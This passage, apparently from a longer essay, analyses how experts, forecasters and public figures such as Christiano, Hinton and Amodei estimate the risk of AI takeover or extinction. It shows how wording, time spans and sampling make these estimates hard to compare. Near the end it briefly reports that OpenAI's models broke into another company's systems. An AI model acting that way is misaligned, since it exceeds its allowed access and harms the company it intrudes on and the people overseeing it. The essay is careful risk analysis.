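The survey dates happen to allow a before-and-after comparison. The 2022 round closed almost four months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the 2023 round came after Altman's Senate testimony and the statement on extinction. Between the two rounds, the median estimate didn't change and the mean fell. The share of researchers who gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance also fell, from 48 to 38 percent. The mean was therefore highest before the warnings peaked. AI Impacts also invited researchers who had published at four more venues in 2023, but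 Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion.

In both years AI Impacts also asked some respondents directly for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 percent each time, and the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. Only 149 people answered this version in 2022, so a change that small is not evidence that estimates rose.

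Over the same period, researchers moved up the date by which they thought such machines had a 50 percent chance of existing, from 2060 to 2047. Neither of these risk questions has a deadline, and respondents answer the first one assuming that the machines will exist. A researcher who thought the technology had a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster could keep that estimate while expecting the disaster thirteen years sooner. Estimates of near-term risk could therefore have risen even though these figures stayed flat.

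Critics have suspected that worried researchers are more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that it paid participants, and that 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of such machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This evidence defends the median well but the mean less well, because a few very worried people can pull the mean up. Grace and colleagues did find that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

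It is also unclear how much these researchers know about this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

The one older baseline is a survey of AI experts that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, with the results reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Those experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three. In the AI Impacts surveys, the means for the equivalent two outcomes add up to 23 percent in 2016 and 31 percent in 2022. The respondents and definitions differed, but the surveys show no steady rise in experts' estimates of the risk.

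### Forecasters and expert panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers. Forecasts for distant dates, such as 2100, couldn't yet be checked against outcomes, so the organisers rewarded participants who best predicted what the others would forecast.

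According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates. That might mean low estimates are more accurate, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small group who often talk to each other, which would also help them guess each other's views.

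Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that in four months of argument neither side changed the other's forecasts much. A follow-up brought together 22 people chosen for their disagreement. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent (Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*).

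*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's later check of 38 short-range questions from the tournament, reported that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well, so their track records don't settle the matter either.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that the institute started in June 2025. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10 percent of humanity to die within five years. The definition was almost the same as in 2022, but this time the institute asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's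 *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts in 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts in 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts surveyed in 2026 gave lower risk estimates for 2100 than those surveyed in 2022, whether they assumed rapid or slow progress. For 2030, the comparison depends on the scenario and on the length of the forecast, since the 2022 experts were looking about eight years ahead and the 2026 experts only four and a half. Per year, the 2026 estimate is about five times as high as the 2022 estimate if progress is rapid, and less than half as high if it is slow. An expert's overall estimate could therefore rise a good deal just because she had come to expect rapid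 progress.

The experts weren't the same people, though. Only about 30 AI experts answered in 2022, and a tournament about existential risk may have attracted experts who were already worried about it. Differences between the estimates in the table could therefore reflect who answered rather than experts changing their minds.

### Probabilities from named people

Comparing estimates of the same kind from one person avoids that problem. The most quoted figure is Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, which he first gave in a 2023 interview. Nolan described it as the chance that AI destroys humanity. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as describing something that goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which would include disasters that most people survive. The paper also quotes Yoshua Bengio's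 figure of 20 percent.

| Person | Date | Harm | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | A catastrophic outcome | None given | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | None given | 10–25% |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover | None given | 22% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2024 | "The existential threat" | None given | More than 50% |
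| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | AI goes very badly | None given | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Human extinction | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |

Amodei gave his 2025 figure at an event held by the news site Axios. It is at the top of his earlier range, so he may have become a little more worried or he may have rounded. His estimate did not fall in the year when Altman was describing the arrival of superintelligence as manageable.

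Hinton's figures vary widely, but he may not have changed his mind. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes both the "more than 50%" from April 2024 and an undated remark that he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years. At a steady yearly risk, 10 percent over 20 years comes to about 15 percent over 30, in the middle of the range he gave BBC radio in December 2024. Hinton has explained that the higher figure is his own impression, and that he usually quotes 10 to 20 percent to allow for the views of colleagues who worry less.

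The figure that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave after Jacob Coxon's resignation, as VandeHei and Allen reported it, is only a minimum. Someone whose estimate had risen from 15 to 60 percent could have written the same words before and after the change.

Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, provides the best evidence that estimates of the risk changed. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote, "I now believe there is a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thought AI research could become fully automated in several months to several years, and that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

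Two months later Christiano was more exact, putting the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The same week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reported that he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. The second figure covers only what AI would be capable of doing. If the two estimates can be combined, Christiano thinks such a system would take over roughly three times in ten.

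In his April 2023 blog post, Christiano put the chance of a takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gave a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The conditions differ, but the 46 and 50 percent estimates are close. His view of the timing did change. In 2023 he was discussing what might follow the invention of powerful AI at some unknown time, and by late 2026 he thought the invention might be months away.

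He had also cautioned in 2023 that his numbers were imprecise and could go from a third to two thirds overnight without new evidence. By that standard, most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

A shorter time span can make a higher estimate look lower. Suppose a researcher said in 2023 that AI had a 20 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and said in 2026 that it had a 10 percent chance of causing it within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, her yearly estimate more than tripled, from about 0.3 percent to a little more than 1 percent, but a newspaper could report that she had halved her estimate. At the new rate, the total risk by 2100 would be about 54 percent.

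The risk probably isn't the same every year. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come mostly around the arrival of superintelligence, after which humanity has either lost control or learned to keep it. If the researcher had always expected superintelligence before 2036, nearly all of her original 20 percent belonged to the next ten years, and she really has halved her estimate. Readers can't tell whether she has without knowing when she expected the danger to come, and people who give such numbers rarely say.

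Estimates also depend on how bad the outcome has to be. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. That is about sixty times the 0.35 percent that AI experts gave for 2030 in the tournament. But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or lasting damage to something like democracy, while in the tournament it meant roughly 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds might not be equivalent across types of harm.

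Journalists sometimes treat different harms as the same. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, cited Christiano's September statement to support a warning about extinction, though Christiano had written about loss of control.

The choice of respondents can matter more than the choice of harm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers in 2023. Some of the gap may be due to the word "unimpeded", which was added to the question, or to the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. But people who attend such an event are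 also presumably more worried about the risk than most.

Estimates of the risk depend partly on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI, the median estimate was 10 percent. The median for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way was 5 percent, although this includes the first outcome and so can't be less likely. In 2022 AI Impacts thought chance might explain the difference, since different people had answered the two versions. The same thing happened in 2023 with 661 and 1,321 answers, so chance is no longer a good explanation. Perhaps people find a disaster more believable when they are told how it would happen.

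Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples.

Even the people who run surveys can misstate what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent probability. It had asked them to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

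A public estimate has consequences for the person who makes it, so it may differ from what that person believes. Hinton quotes a lower number than the one he privately finds most plausible. Executives' published estimates may be too low if Coxon was right that they are cautious with the press, or too high if the warnings are advertising. Anonymous surveys avoid most of this problem, but the people who know unreleased models best make up a tiny part of their samples. Even Christiano's move from "meaningful risk" in September to about 10 percent in November may show only that he had decided to be more specific.

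### Attention, and counts of what firms said

Public concern about AI is easier to track than executives' estimates. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It rose to 52 percent in 2023, then was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025.

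Public concern therefore rose in the year of the loudest warnings, while AI researchers' estimates stayed flat. Concern then didn't fall when Altman and others began to sound calmer. Downs's attention cycle would predict a decline, but Pew's question measures concern, not attention, and someone can tell a pollster every summer that AI worries her without thinking about it in between. The question's phrase "daily life" also suggests jobs, privacy and fake videos more than extinction.

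Audience figures come closer to measuring attention, but for resignation posts they cover only Leike's, Sharma's and Coxon's. Those three were chosen because they were newsworthy, so they can't show how attention changed over time. Nisbet and Huge's count of newspaper articles on genetically modified crops is a better model because it included the years when almost nobody was interested.

The evidence on what firms said has a similar weakness, because the Future of Life Institute's lists include only selected remarks by executives. To find out whether Altman really warned less often in 2025, someone would have to study OpenAI the way Supran and Oreskes studied oil companies, by collecting all of its blog posts and its executives' speeches and interviews and counting how many mentioned extinction or loss of control each month.

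Counts of AI risks in companies' annual reports provide little evidence about AI developers, because they mostly cover companies that use AI rather than develop it. But the counts rose steeply, which suggests that a softer tone from one chief executive may not have spread to business in general.

### 2023, 2025 and 2026

AI researchers' estimates of the chance that advanced AI would end in catastrophe did not rise in 2023, and by one measure they fell. Their estimates of the risk over the next decade or two may well have risen, since they now expected human-level machines much sooner, but AI Impacts didn't ask them about that period. Nobody has comparable figures from before ChatGPT for the executives who signed the extinction statement, though Altman's 2015 essay suggests that his estimate was already high.

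It is unclear whether estimates of the risk rose or fell in 2025. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 the results were still "coming soon". The expert panels that began in 2025 had no earlier answers to compare with. Amodei and Hinton gave figures in line with their previous ones, but neither had softened his warnings, so their figures are not evidence about those who had. Altman gave no probability, so he may have become less worried or only more careful about what he said.

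At least one well-informed person, Christiano, wrote that his estimate of near-term risk had risen in 2026. Several of Anthropic's researchers said they were frightened, but not that they were more frightened than the year before. We don't know whether the field as a whole became more worried, because the institute's panel finished its forecasts on 10 June, six weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. The institute has begun asking the panel old questions again, starting with one from its first survey (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If it repeats the question about catastrophe, the answers will show whether the summer of 2026 changed many minds outside the companies.
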